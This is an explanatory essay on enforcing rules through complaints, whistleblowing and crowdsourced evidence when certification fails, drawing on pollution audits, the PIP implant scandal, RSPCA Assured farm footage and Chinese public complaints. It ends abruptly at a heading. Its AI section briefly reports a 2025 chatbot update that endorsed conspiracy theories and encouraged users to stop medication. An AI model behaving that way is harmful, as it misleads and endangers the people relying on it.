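# Public complaints and crowdsourced evidence as a way to enforce AI rules when certification fails

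## How certification, complaints and enforcement work

Certification is a statement by an assessor that a product, site or organisation meets a set standard. Governments use it because they cannot inspect every implant, factory or farm themselves, and buyers and regulators then trust the certificate. Some laws on artificial intelligence, including the European Union's AI Act, rely partly on certification. When a certificate is wrong, the evidence may have to come from people who had no part in issuing it, such as patients, neighbours, campaigners or researchers, and someone with power has to act on it.

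The terms used in certification come from engineering standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international glossary, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It classes assessors by their stake in the result. A first party is the maker, a second party has a user's interest in the product (a buyer, for example), and a third party is independent of the maker and has no such interest. Certification in the strict sense is "third-party attestation", a definition repeated in *What is certification?* (2021), a page by IAF, the former world association of accreditation bodies. In regulation, conformity assessment is the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the rules, and it is called self-certification when the maker alone makes the declaration. A note in the ISO/IEC glossary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces,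 adds that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not by itself give any legal guarantee.

A certificate shows less than people tend to assume. It covers only the requirements in the standard, and it is based on what the assessor saw on the day of the assessment.

### Four ways a certificate goes wrong

The company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who finds fault risks losing a client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Independent technicians repeated the readings at a sample of plants and found that 29% of audits had falsely put the plant below the legal limit, often only just below it. Plants paid an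 average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the researchers' estimate of what the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers had randomly assigned half of the 473 plants to a new arrangement in which they could no longer pick their auditor. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, technicians re-measured a random sample of readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Because the researchers tested the changes together, the experiment cannot show which ones caused the improvement.

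The same conflict is already visible in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that many experts in the field hold equity in those companies. It calls for public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and disclosure of financial ties. These measures are milder than Gujarat's, where the plants lost the power to choose and pay their auditors.

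Announced visits are another weakness, since they give the company time to prepare. Auditors and industry experts interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) described consultancies that coach garment workers in their answers and help factories produce fake records before an inspection. The effect of a known date is easier to measure in air monitoring, which is not certification but has the same flaw. Many American monitors run only one day in six, on a calendar that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air on watched and unwatched days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on watched days, and the gap exceeded 7% where a county had recently come close to the legal limit. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day.

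The EPA Office of Inspector General later found something similar in its *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Where monitors ran one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on the days they were off. Among the sites with worse air on off-days, 18% passed the federal standard but would have failed if this difference had been counted. The inspectors stressed that this did not prove malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA agreed to restrict circulation of the monitoring calendar.

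There is less evidence than one might expect for the obvious remedy, unannounced inspections. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, cite a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital visits were no better at detecting problems than announced ones. Australia has nevertheless required short-notice visits to its hospitals since July 2023. Surprise probably matters more for problems a company can hide within hours, such as a drum of chemicals, than for a hospital's habits, which are harder to hide.

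Even an honest certification visit shows only how an organisation performs at the time. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015) followed 27 measures at one hospital in Abu Dhabi for a year before its accreditation and three years after. Before the visit, 74% of the measures were rising. Afterwards, the trend worsened significantly in 48% of them, although some of that may only mean that scores near 100% had stopped rising. Three years later, performance was still about 20 percentage points higher than at the start. The study covered a single hospital and had no comparison group, but it suggests that preparing for a visit can bring lasting improvement and that inspectors still see an organisation at close to its best.

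Finally, the standard or the method may leave out what matters. Human Rights Watch cites figures for Bangladesh from ELEVATE, a large auditing firm. In ELEVATE's survey of workers, 30% had seen or suffered sexual harassment, while its factory audits over the same period recorded inhumane treatment of any kind, including harassment, at a rate of 0.18%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that does not explain such a wide gap. ELEVATE has acknowledged that social audits "are not designed to capture" violations such as forced labour and harassment.

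### False, weak and out-of-date certificates

An outsider who finds something wrong at a certified company may be looking at any of three situations, and they call for different responses.

A certificate is false when the product never met the standard. Evidence of the product's actual condition directly contradicts it, and a regulator can withdraw the certificate and punish whoever lied. Many of the Gujarat audits were false in this way.

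Sometimes a certificate is accurate but the standard behind it is weak. A complaint will then fail, however shocking the footage or test result, because the company has broken no rule that the certificate covers. The evidence may still help to change the standard or persuade customers to stop trusting the label.

A product may also change after certification, so that a certificate that was correct when issued no longer describes it. Someone outside the company needs dated evidence to show the change. The usual remedy is a new assessment, plus a penalty if the company had a duty to report the change.

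The different reasons certification fails can look the same from outside. A woman harassed by her supervisor at a certified factory can't tell whether the auditors covered up the harassment, never asked about it, or finished the audit before the supervisor arrived last month.

### From observation to sanction

For outside evidence to enforce a rule, someone must notice a problem, recognise it as a breach, and report it. The report must reach a body with the power to deal with it, and that body must verify the claim and impose a sanction that changes what the company does.

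A French scandal shows how slowly this process can go. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with silicone gel, most of which failed to meet the rules. PIP had chosen its own certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The health ministry and AFSSAPS, then the French medicines and devices agency, reconstructed the history at a minister's request in AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*.

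Surgeons noticed ruptured PIP implants early on, but every brand of implant sometimes ruptures, and until 2009 the rate that doctors reported for PIP looked similar to its competitors'. Few doctors filed reports. The agency received 8 from them in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, and it analysed the 2008 figures only in the middle of 2009. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no answer. His warnings, a separate tip-off and the rising numbers led the agency to summon the company at the end of 2009, and it found some of the company's answers inconsistent. Inspectors visited the site on 16 March 2010. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that they found six discarded containers of industrial silicone there. The agency suspended the implants on 29 March.

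Between March 2010 and December 2011, eleven times as many reports came in as in the previous nine years, and many concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009. Publicity will have sent some women for a check-up they would otherwise have skipped, but a lot of the evidence had existed for a year or two without reaching anyone who could use it.

AFSSAPS doubts that even a surprise inspection would have caught so elaborate a fraud earlier. The agency is judging its own record, but its view has some support. Richards reports in *Breast Implants Arrest Made* that PIP's founder admitted telling employees to hide the gel from inspectors. In 2010, however, the inspectors had a reason to search. Outside evidence could also oblige the certifier to act. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier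 had no general duty under the directive then in force to make surprise visits or examine the devices, but that it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations once it had evidence that a device might not comply.

Losses at each step multiply. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, starting with 1,000 breaches. In the middle column, 70% of cases get through each step. The right-hand column is the same except that only 10% of the people who recognise a breach report it.

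| Step | 70% survive every step | Only 10% report |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 700 | 700 |
| They recognise a breach | 490 | 490 |
| They report it | 343 | 49 |
| The report reaches the right body | 240 | 34 |
| The body verifies it | 168 | 24 |
| The body imposes a sanction | 118 | 17 |
| The company changes its behaviour | 82 | 12 |

No single step in the middle column looks alarming, yet fewer than one breach in eight ends in a sanction. In the right-hand column, getting 20% of people to report instead of 10% doubles the number of breaches that end in a sanction, while making any one of the 70% steps perfect raises it by 43% at most. Where hardly anyone reports, tougher penalties and better-staffed investigators will not achieve much by themselves.

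The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes each breach has only one potential witness. If 20 people could each notice, recognise and report the breach at the rates in the right-hand column, each would have about a 3.4% chance of getting a report to the right body, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 50%. This assumes that the 20 act independently, but often they do not, because whatever hides a breach from one person tends to hide it from the others.

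### Who brings the evidence, and what they can see

A complaint is a report to an authority, by someone outside the company, that a rule has been broken. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale. Complainants mostly see their own case and little of what produced it, but the authority can get access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. A complaint therefore only has to give the authority enough reason to investigate, without proving the case.

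An incident report is easier to file than a complaint because it only has to record that a system caused harm, or nearly did, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A surgeon could report a ruptured breast implant without suspecting the gel inside it. Companies often have to file incident reports too, which creates a risk that most of the evidence about a product will come from its manufacturer. From 2004 to 2006, most of the reports about PIP implants came from PIP.

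Whistleblowers are insiders, usually employees or contractors. They have the most to lose by complaining, but they can see things outsiders can't, including internal records and whether a breach was deliberate. One person from the PIP production line could have quickly answered questions that years of rupture statistics left open.

In outside testing, a researcher, journalist or campaign group examines the product or its effects directly, so no victim or insider has to come forward. But testers see only behaviour and have to infer its cause. For example, Zou's satellite data could show that the air was dirtier on days without monitoring, but not which factory was responsible.

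In private enforcement, a person or group takes the rule-breaker to court instead of waiting for the state to act. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her PIP implants removed, claimed €40,000 from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. A lawsuit can bypass an unresponsive regulator, and in some countries it can force the defendant to hand over documents. But it requires money, a law that allows the claim, and a defendant able to pay. PIP was insolvent by then, and the European judges left the conditions for the certifier's liability to national law.

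Crowdsourced evidence consists of records, tests or accounts gathered by many people outside the company and the regulator. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such reports about one system over time and acting on the pattern. The company, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the scheme. By contrast, the paper notes, the well-known AI incident databases mostly collect news events about any AI system, and schemes for disclosing flaws tend to fix one bug at a time. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no aggregated reporting scheme in mainstream use for AI. Deciding when reports amount to a pattern is a separate statistical problem.

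### Why AI is hard to observe from outside

A public chatbot is in one way easier to check than a factory, because anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to it from home. But many of the AI systems that matter most are not public, and people can't complain about a system if they don't know it was used on them. A letter refusing a loan need not mention an algorithm, and a patient may never learn that software drafted the doctor's notes. Someone who does know still sees only one decision, and discrimination usually shows up only when somebody compares many.

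Chatbots also normally choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a harmless answer in one run and a dangerous one in the next. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, again an invented figure, an official who repeats the test once has a 98% chance of missing it, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Both a single screenshot and a company's failure to reproduce it are therefore weak evidence of how often a system misbehaves.

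An AI product can also change overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI, in Dai and colleagues' words, "quietly pushed an update" to the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Public complaints worked quickly in this case without a formal channel, but the fault seemed to affect everybody, and the results were funny or alarming enough to share. Dai and colleagues expect that news of a fault would not spread like that if it affected a small group of users in less striking ways. The version that produced such a fault might no longer be running by the time anyone identified it.

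## Undercover filming on certified British farms

Shoppers cannot see how a farmer kept the hen that laid their eggs, so many rely on a label. One of the best known in Britain is RSPCA Assured, which the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), an animal welfare charity, launched in 1994 as Freedom Food. The scheme has about 4,000 members, including farms, hatcheries, hauliers and slaughterhouses. In 2024 campaigners published secret footage from dozens of member farms, and the RSPCA commissioned a review based on random visits. The footage and the review could both be accurate, even though they seemed to contradict each other.

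To join, a farm must pass a full assessment against the RSPCA's welfare standards for its species. RSPCA Assured's *Assessments* puts the average at 760 standards per member, up from the roughly 500 the charity cited in 2024. An assessor returns once a year and may also make unannounced spot checks. The scheme can formally warn, suspend or expel a farm that fails and does not fix the problem quickly. Removing the label is its heaviest penalty, because only the state can enforce the law.

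### The footage and the RSPCA's response

In June 2024 the campaign group Animal Rising published a report and footage from 45 farms that it said belonged to the scheme. It alleged widespread suffering and many breaches of the law, and called on the RSPCA to drop the scheme. The broadcaster Chris Packham, then the charity's president, and Caroline Lucas, a vice-president, wanted the scheme suspended.

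The RSPCA kept the scheme running and sent its assessors to the farms. According to its published reply, eight of the 45 farms were not members, but three others that the campaigners had misidentified were members. That left 40 to investigate. The assessors found 90 breaches of the standards on 22 farms. Three farms lost their membership and nine received lesser sanctions, such as formal warnings and extra visits. The RSPCA said that most of the allegations "were not evident on investigation" and that it had found no widespread suffering.

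"Not evident" is a weaker finding than "untrue", because the assessors came after the film was public, when any farm in it had reason to expect them. Meat chickens live only weeks, so some of the birds on film had probably been slaughtered by then. Still, the visits led to action against 12 of the 40 farms, all of them certified. The campaigners had also made significant mistakes. Nearly one in five of the farms they named was outside the scheme they were accusing, and film of a suffering animal is little use against a certifier unless it also shows where and when it was shot.

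In December 2024 Animal Rising released footage from three slaughterhouses and a salmon harvesting station. RSPCA Assured responded faster this time. It immediately suspended the three slaughterhouses, alerted the other schemes that certified them, and reported the allegations to the Food Standards Agency, which enforces the law in slaughterhouses. It later expelled one for significant welfare failings. The other two returned to the scheme with formal warnings, six extra unannounced visits over a year, and a requirement to report monthly on any welfare incidents recorded by their CCTV. Packham and Lucas resigned that month.

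The RSPCA established that none of the cows and sheep in the film belonged to the scheme. A slaughterhouse can handle certified and uncertified animals in the same building, so cruelty filmed there may involve animals that the label never covered. This is a fair defence of the label but a weaker defence of the slaughterhouse, since the same staff may handle both groups. RSPCA Assured already used CCTV to monitor slaughter plants, but the investigation started only after someone filmed with a hidden camera.

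### The Crowe review

While its assessors were dealing with the first set of footage, the RSPCA hired Crowe, an accountancy and audit firm, to review the whole scheme. According to Crowe's summary, *RSPCA Assured* (October 2024), the firm chose 225 farm sites at random, in proportion to the species in the scheme, and inspectors arrived unannounced. They completed full assessments at 200 sites and recorded 294 non-compliances. Half the farms had none, and 93% had fewer than five. Crowe concluded that the scheme was "operating effectively".

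In half of the visits, either an outside audit company did the inspection or an independent auditor accompanied an assessor from RSPCA Assured. The scheme's own staff carried out the rest. Crowe found no significant difference between the numbers of problems that staff and the outside company recorded. This is decent evidence that the staff were not being lenient with members, although both groups could have missed the same problems.

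Some of the headline figures make the scheme look better than they should. The RSPCA presented the result as fewer than five failures out of more than 500 standards, but the inspectors did not check all 500. They concentrated on the animals' welfare and skipped many of the records. The scheme also did not grade failures by severity, so a shortage of straw bales and an untreated injury would each have counted as one failure. Crowe says that most of the 294 failures were minor or administrative, but its summary does not give the number of serious ones. Crowe recommended a grading system, which the RSPCA agreed to introduce.

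The 25 incomplete visits also matter. Most of these sites had no RSPCA Assured animals that day, but in a minority of cases the farm refused the inspectors or they could not get in within a reasonable time, generally an hour. A few refusals could easily change an estimate of how many farms are hiding something terrible, even though they would hardly change an average.

Half the farms had no non-compliances, but that figure counts farms rather than animals. About 18 million of the roughly 22.5 million animals at the visited sites were salmon or trout. Salmon sites had the most non-compliances, six on average, mainly because welfare data were missing and inspectors could not verify paperwork, and two sites accounted for much of that.

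Crowe found about as many problems on surprise visits as the scheme finds on planned ones, and took this as a sign that planned visits work. The Danish hospital trial had a similar result. But a surprise visit only removes the time to prepare. A worker who kicks cows can still stop when a stranger walks into the barn, whereas he doesn't know when a hidden camera is filming him.

### What footage and random visits can each show

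Crowe did not visit the farms that Animal Rising filmed, so its review neither confirms nor refutes the footage. The two sets of inspections can still be compared, at least roughly.

| | Filmed farms, inspected by RSPCA Assured | Random farms in the Crowe review |
|---|---|---|
| Farms assessed | 40 | 200 |
| Farms with no breach found | 45% | 50% |
| Average breaches per farm | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Farms with many breaches | 10% had six or more | 7% had five or more |

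The filmed farms did somewhat worse, though not by as much as the footage might suggest. Perhaps they were fairly ordinary farms that looked unusually bad on film. Or perhaps a count of breaches is a poor measure of what the cameras recorded, in which case the good scores in the random sample are less reassuring. The inspections differed in timing and probably in thoroughness, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

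One authentic, dated film of a sick animal left untreated shows a failure at that farm, however many other farms comply. But campaigners choose which farms to enter and which footage to publish, so their films cannot show how common such failures are. To estimate that, a group would have to pick farms at random and report on all of them, including those where it filmed no failures.

A random sample has the opposite weakness. It can estimate how often ordinary problems occur, but it can easily miss severe ones that are rare. Suppose that a share *p* of farms has a severe failing that any inspector would recognise. The chance that 200 random farms include none of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 200 times:

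(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. So even if inspectors had found no severe failings at the 200 farms, the 95% upper bound on the share of farms with such failings would be about 1.5%. In a scheme of 4,000 farms, that is about 60, more than Animal Rising filmed. The bound would be higher if inspectors had found any severe failings or overlooked some. If they recognised only half of the severe failings at the farms they visited, it would double to about 3%, or about 120 farms.

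A bigger sample would narrow the range, but sampling is not really the scheme's main difficulty, since its assessors already visit every member once a year and made around 3,700 visits in 2023. If severe failings persist on certified farms, assessors probably can't see them during a visit, or the failings start after the assessor leaves. The RSPCA's promise to explore more CCTV seems more useful against rough handling than its promise of more surprise visits, provided that someone independent watches the recordings.

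### The argument over the standard

Much of the dispute is about the standards themselves rather than whether farms follow them. PETA UK, an animal rights group, belongs to a coalition called For All Animals that wants the RSPCA to stop certifying what it calls factory farming. PETA UK's petition, *Tell the RSPCA to End Support for Factory Farming!*, accuses the charity of lending its trusted name to the confinement and killing of animals on an industrial scale. In November 2026 another group, Viva!, published material from covert cameras at a free-range egg farm in the RSPCA's scheme. Viva!'s *Investigation* (2026) presents it as a case against free-range egg production in general. These critics would object even to a farm that met every standard, so an inspector's finding that a farm complies does not answer their complaint that the certificate is weak.

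In its defence, the RSPCA cites a report that the state carries out welfare investigations on just 3% of farms, and says that dairy cattle, beef cattle, sheep, turkeys, salmon and trout have no specific legal protection. Its standards ban cages and fast-growing chickens that struggle to stand. The charity argues that if it withdrew, nobody else would do the work and conditions would get worse. It also says its research shows that the public takes the label to mean a better life than on standard farms, which is a more modest claim than a good life.

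This is a serious argument, since many shoppers would go on buying meat and eggs without the label. But the Crowe review does not test it. The RSPCA says Crowe concluded that the scheme improves animal welfare, yet Crowe visited no farms outside the scheme for comparison. The critics' case for ending certification is also incomplete, because it depends partly on what farmers and shoppers would do next, and film of conditions inside a barn is not enough to predict that.

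Campaigners have since filmed covertly on farms outside the RSPCA's label. In November 2026 the Animal Justice Project published footage from ten farms in the assurance schemes of Arla, a dairy cooperative. A welfare expert who reviewed it for the campaigners counted more than 360 potential breaches, including 50 cases of lameness (Montague, 2026, *Udder disgrace at Morrisons*). Arla opened an investigation, and the supermarket Tesco suspended supplies from some of the farms, saying it did not buy from others. A large customer can act on footage before a certifier has finished investigating, and a farm may fear losing that customer more than losing a label. Animal Rising has meanwhile turned to the government, and in September it released previously unseen film to support a legal challenge over factory farming (Vegan FTA, 2026, *Animal Rising Publishes Factory Farm Footage in UK Legal Push*).

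### How the law treats covert footage

People who film secretly on farms usually get in by trespassing or by taking a job there. In England and Wales, entering a barn without permission is normally a civil wrong, for which the owner can sue. It becomes a crime, aggravated trespass, if the intruder does something there meant to obstruct or disrupt lawful work. Quietly leaving a camera overnight may not meet that test.

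In the United States, where campaigners have often taken jobs on farms, several states passed laws aimed at undercover filming. Critics call them "ag-gag" laws, and federal appeals courts have reviewed them on free-speech grounds. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit struck down Idaho's ban on secretly recording a farm's operations, but let the state punish people who lie to get a job there with the intention of harming the business. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit upheld Iowa's ban on entering a farm under false pretences but struck down its ban on false statements in job applications, because it covered even lies that made no difference to the hiring. Iowa had already passed two narrower laws by then, and in 2024 the same court rejected challenges to them, including one against extra penalties for trespassers who use a camera. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit ruled that North Carolina could not apply its law,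 which let employers sue over undercover recording, to newsgathering. Broadly, these courts have protected the act of recording more than the deception or trespass that made it possible, but what is protected varies by region.

Australia's highest court has considered what should happen to the film. The case began at an abattoir in Eurobin, Victoria, where The Game Meats Company slaughters goats for export. *The Game Meats Company of Australia Pty Ltd v Farm Transparency International* (Burley, Jackman and Horan, 2025) sets out the facts. On seven nights between January and April 2024, people working for the campaign group Farm Transparency International crawled under the fence to install and collect hidden cameras. On 3 May the group sent a 14-minute film to the federal agriculture department as a complaint. Two days later an official forwarded the complaint to the company, which would have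 spoiled any surprise inspection.

After hearing nothing from the department, the group sent the film to the television network Channel Seven in mid-May. On 17 May the network ran a story without showing the film, the group put the film on its own website, and the company went to court. A temporary injunction soon took the film offline. Farm Transparency Project's *Right to Know* says the film shows goats escaping their restraints and sometimes dying fully conscious. The trial judge observed more cautiously that some goats appeared not to be unconscious when workers cut their throats. That would conflict with the Australian standard, which requires stunning first. The litigation, however, was about who could control the film.

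In December 2024 the Federal Court of Australia's trial judge awarded the company A$130,000 for the group's trespass, including A$100,000 as punishment, but did not stop the group from publishing the film (*The Game Meats Company of Australia v Farm Transparency International Ltd*, 2024). In August 2025 the appeal judges declared that the group held the copyright in trust for the company, meaning that it was the legal owner but had to use its rights for the company's benefit. They ordered the group to sign those rights over to the company, delete the film and name everyone who had received a copy. The group could still share the images, but only with the agriculture department.

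Before the High Court, the company's barristers Hayes, Anderson and McComish (2026) argued that damages alone were inadequate because they would leave the group free to profit from its wrongdoing, and that the courts already had enough flexibility to protect regulators and legitimate media that had taken no part in it. Two organisations that joined the case as friends of the court, the Human Rights Law Centre and the Alliance for Journalists' Freedom, saw a danger to those regulators and media, because a company that owned the copyright could sue a broadcaster for showing evidence of the company's own conduct.

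The High Court of Australia gave its final ruling in *Farm Transparency International Limited v The Game Meats Company of Australia* on 11 November 2026. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *The public’s ability to hold power to account* (2026) reports that the judges set aside the copyright order but barred the group from publishing the film and told it to destroy its copies. The trespasser therefore loses the evidence, but people who received it innocently need not fear a copyright claim from the abattoir.

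Hicks and Bromberg (2026), two law lecturers, point out in *Australia* that this protection only helps if the footage reaches someone else before a court steps in. Campaigners now have a reason to send film to journalists immediately instead of giving the regulator time to respond. The judges probably did not want this, since they had pointed to the regulator as the proper channel for such complaints. Hicks and Bromberg reply that the agriculture department is also responsible for the industry's productivity, a possible conflict of interest that an official inquiry flagged in 2016. They add that a regulator can only enforce existing rules, and much of what campaigners film in slaughterhouses is legal.

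## Public appeals against polluting factories in China

Like Australia's agriculture department, the environmental bureaus of Chinese cities have to police industries that the government also wants to grow, but they have far better evidence than footage from hidden cameras in barns. China's biggest polluting factories have sensors whose hourly emissions readings are published online, so anyone can see which factories broke the limit yesterday. Even so, more than a third of these factories broke a limit in 2019. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints would make officials enforce the rules, and whether it mattered who could see the complaints.

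### Violations that everyone can see

The monitoring system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75% of China's industrial emissions. Sensors at their chimneys and drains send readings to the local bureau. In 2013 the central government began requiring provinces and cities to publish these readings online, but Dialogue Earth's *People power* reports that the websites were not largely in place nationwide until 2016.

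Officials must visit a plant to confirm a violation before penalizing it for a reading above the limit, because sensors break down and concentrations can spike when a plant stops production. Before imposing a large fine or closing the plant, they must also issue a warning, wait a month and inspect again. If the plant has fixed the problem by then, there is no penalty.

The researchers joined a few inspections and found that almost all the large plants already had the equipment they needed to comply. Some plants sometimes switched it off because it used so much energy. Compliance could therefore improve quickly if switching it off became riskier.

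Officials at two bureaus said that local politicians often told them unofficially not to harm production or jobs, but that a protest over pollution could end a career. Officials under these pressures have reason to tolerate a violation that nobody has noticed and to act on one that might lead to a protest. The researchers therefore expected a public complaint to work better than a private one.

### How the experiment worked

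The researchers randomly assigned every plant to one of three groups. About a seventh were a control group, and nobody in the experiment complained when these plants broke a limit. For another five-sevenths, a volunteer complained privately. Some volunteers contacted the bureau through the government's website or hotline, or by direct message on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Others phoned the factory, or both the factory and the hotline. For the last seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint publicly on Weibo and tagged the bureau, so anyone could read it and see whether the bureau replied. The public and private complaints had essentially the same content.

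The experiment ran from 6 May to 31 December 2020. Each day an algorithm listed the plants whose average emissions over the previous 24 hours had exceeded a limit. Twelve graduate students in environmental science, who did not know which group a plant belonged to, then removed the false alarms, reducing the number of apparent violations from 12,596 to 5,366.

Volunteers recruited through three environmental groups filed the complaints, and about 15 volunteers were available on an average day. Each complaint named the factory, the pollutant and the date, but no organisation. The volunteers attached a screenshot of the official reading where the channel allowed it. They filed 2,941 complaints in all, because control plants received none and the researchers did not complain about the same plant twice in a week.

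The official sensors also provided the outcome data. The researchers looked at whether each plant broke a limit on each day, the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air, and chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of water pollution based on how much oxygen the waste uses up as it breaks down. They compared the change in each group after the complaints began with the change in the control group.

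### Fewer violations, especially after public complaints

On an average day, 0.94% of the control plants broke a limit. The table shows how the other groups compared, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | 24% lower | 62% lower |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration | 4.5% lower (10% lower to 1% higher) | 12.2% lower (6% to 19% lower) |
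| Chemical oxygen demand | 0.7% lower (3% lower to 2% higher) | 3.7% lower (8% lower to roughly no change) |

Public complaints clearly reduced violations and air pollution, but the evidence that they reduced water pollution is weaker. Private complaints had no statistically significant effect on either type of pollution.

The 62% estimate is uncertain. The paper rounds the standard errors for violations too heavily to calculate an exact interval, but they are compatible with a true reduction of 45% or 80%. Buntaine and colleagues also modelled the number of violations per week. The coefficients from that model convert to a reduction of about 42% for public complaints (28% to 54%) and 27% for private ones (10% to 40%). Public complaints reduced violations more than private ones in both models, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

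Nearly all of the fall in violations came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. Emissions of more than double the limit became rarer. At the plants that improved, emissions often fell below 40% of the limit, as one would expect if they had switched their pollution-control equipment back on. Many of the falsified audits in Gujarat, by contrast, reported emissions just under the limit.

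Because the same sensors triggered the complaints and measured their effect, a plant could have improved its record by tampering with them. The researchers checked for missing hours and implausibly low readings, and found that neither was more common at plants that faced complaints. Separate air-quality stations, which the factories could not tamper with, also recorded slightly cleaner air in cities where more plants faced complaints.

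### Why an audience mattered

Only the public posts on Weibo produced a large improvement. Direct messages to the same bureau, also sent on Weibo, worked no better than calls to the hotline. This suggests that being visible to the public mattered more than the technology used.

To test this further, the researchers hired a social media company to promote a random half of the public posts. The promoted posts averaged 10.6 likes and shares, compared with 0.7 for the others. The bureaus replied to about 16% of the unpromoted posts, and promotion raised this by 6 percentage points, or about 40%, with a standard error of 3 points. Promotion also made replies that included proof of an inspection about 65% more common, from a base of 7%. This second result covers only inspections that officials chose to publicise, so it leaves out any they carried out without replying on Weibo.

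Promoting complaints may also have reduced repeat violations. Among plants whose first complaint was an ordinary post, 32% broke a limit again during the experiment. The share was 8 or 9 points lower among plants whose first complaint was promoted, but this comparison covers only about 330 plants and has a standard error of around 5 points.

Ten likes is a small number, but it was three or four times what similar posts by environmental groups usually received. The officials could not know that the researchers had paid for them. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) write in their summary for a general audience, *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution*, that the promotion created "at least the appearance of growing public support". The posts did not prompt other people to file more complaints. Officials apparently responded to the possibility of wide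 public support, so someone with a grudge and a small budget could create the same impression about a factory that had done nothing wrong.

Heads of local environmental bureaus serve five-year terms, and most promotions come at the end of a term, so the researchers assumed that chiefs in their last three years would care more about pleasing superiors. Before the experiment, plants under these chiefs were more likely to break the limits, which fits the idea that officials tolerate pollution for the sake of growth. Once the complaints began, public posts reduced violations about three times as much under these chiefs as under newer ones. The researchers did not assign chiefs to cities at random, so other differences between the cities could explain some of these results.

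Two findings fit the theory less well. In some messages the volunteers threatened to report the matter to a higher level of government or to the media, and neither threat made a clear difference. The first result is easy to explain, because higher levels of government could already see complaints made through the official hotline and website. The second is harder to explain, since press coverage would be far more visible than a Weibo post. Perhaps officials did not believe a threat from an anonymous stranger.

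Officials replied to private complaints much more often than to public ones. About 59% of the private complaints to government received a formal reply and 21% received proof of an inspection, compared with 16% and 7% of ordinary Weibo posts. The comparison is rough, because the plants that kept breaking the limits may have differed between the groups. Still, it shows that a high reply rate is weak evidence that complaints are working. Officials may have dealt with some public posts by phoning the factory without answering the volunteer.

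The factories themselves may also have feared the publicity. The researchers doubt this because makers of finished goods, who presumably care more about their public image, did not respond more strongly than makers of intermediate goods. That test is fairly indirect, so although the experiment shows that publicity reduced violations, it is less clear how much of the effect came through the officials.

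### Whether attention simply moved

A bureau with one team of inspectors might send it to the factory people are complaining about and neglect the rest. If the neglected factories then polluted more, complaints would do little for the city as a whole. The experiment would also overestimate the benefits of complaints, because its control group would be among the neglected factories.

To check for this, the researchers varied the number of complaints between cities. They assigned 95% of the plants to one of the complaint groups in a randomly chosen 60% of cities, and 70% of the plants in the other cities. If complaints merely shifted attention from some plants to others, the control plants should have done worse in the cities with more complaints.

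Violations among control plants were about the same in both sets of cities, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of a third or more where complaints were common. The air-quality stations give better evidence because they also detect pollution from factories too small to have official sensors. Sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower in the cities with more complaints, although the result was significant only at the 10% level. Complaints therefore probably reduced total pollution, and there is no sign that displacement cancelled out the benefit.

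This test compared cities with many complaints to cities with even more, and most of the complaints were private. The volunteers made only about 660 public posts, or two per city over eight months, so it is hard to know what would happen if people complained publicly about every violation. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that this would prevent 51,000 violations a year if factories responded as they did in the experiment. They put the cost of the volunteers' time at about 170,000 yuan (roughly $24,000) and the value of the reduced pollution at 360 million yuan or more, not counting what the factories would spend. But officials may worry less about a post with ten likes when there is one about every factory in the city.

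### What the volunteers did not have to do

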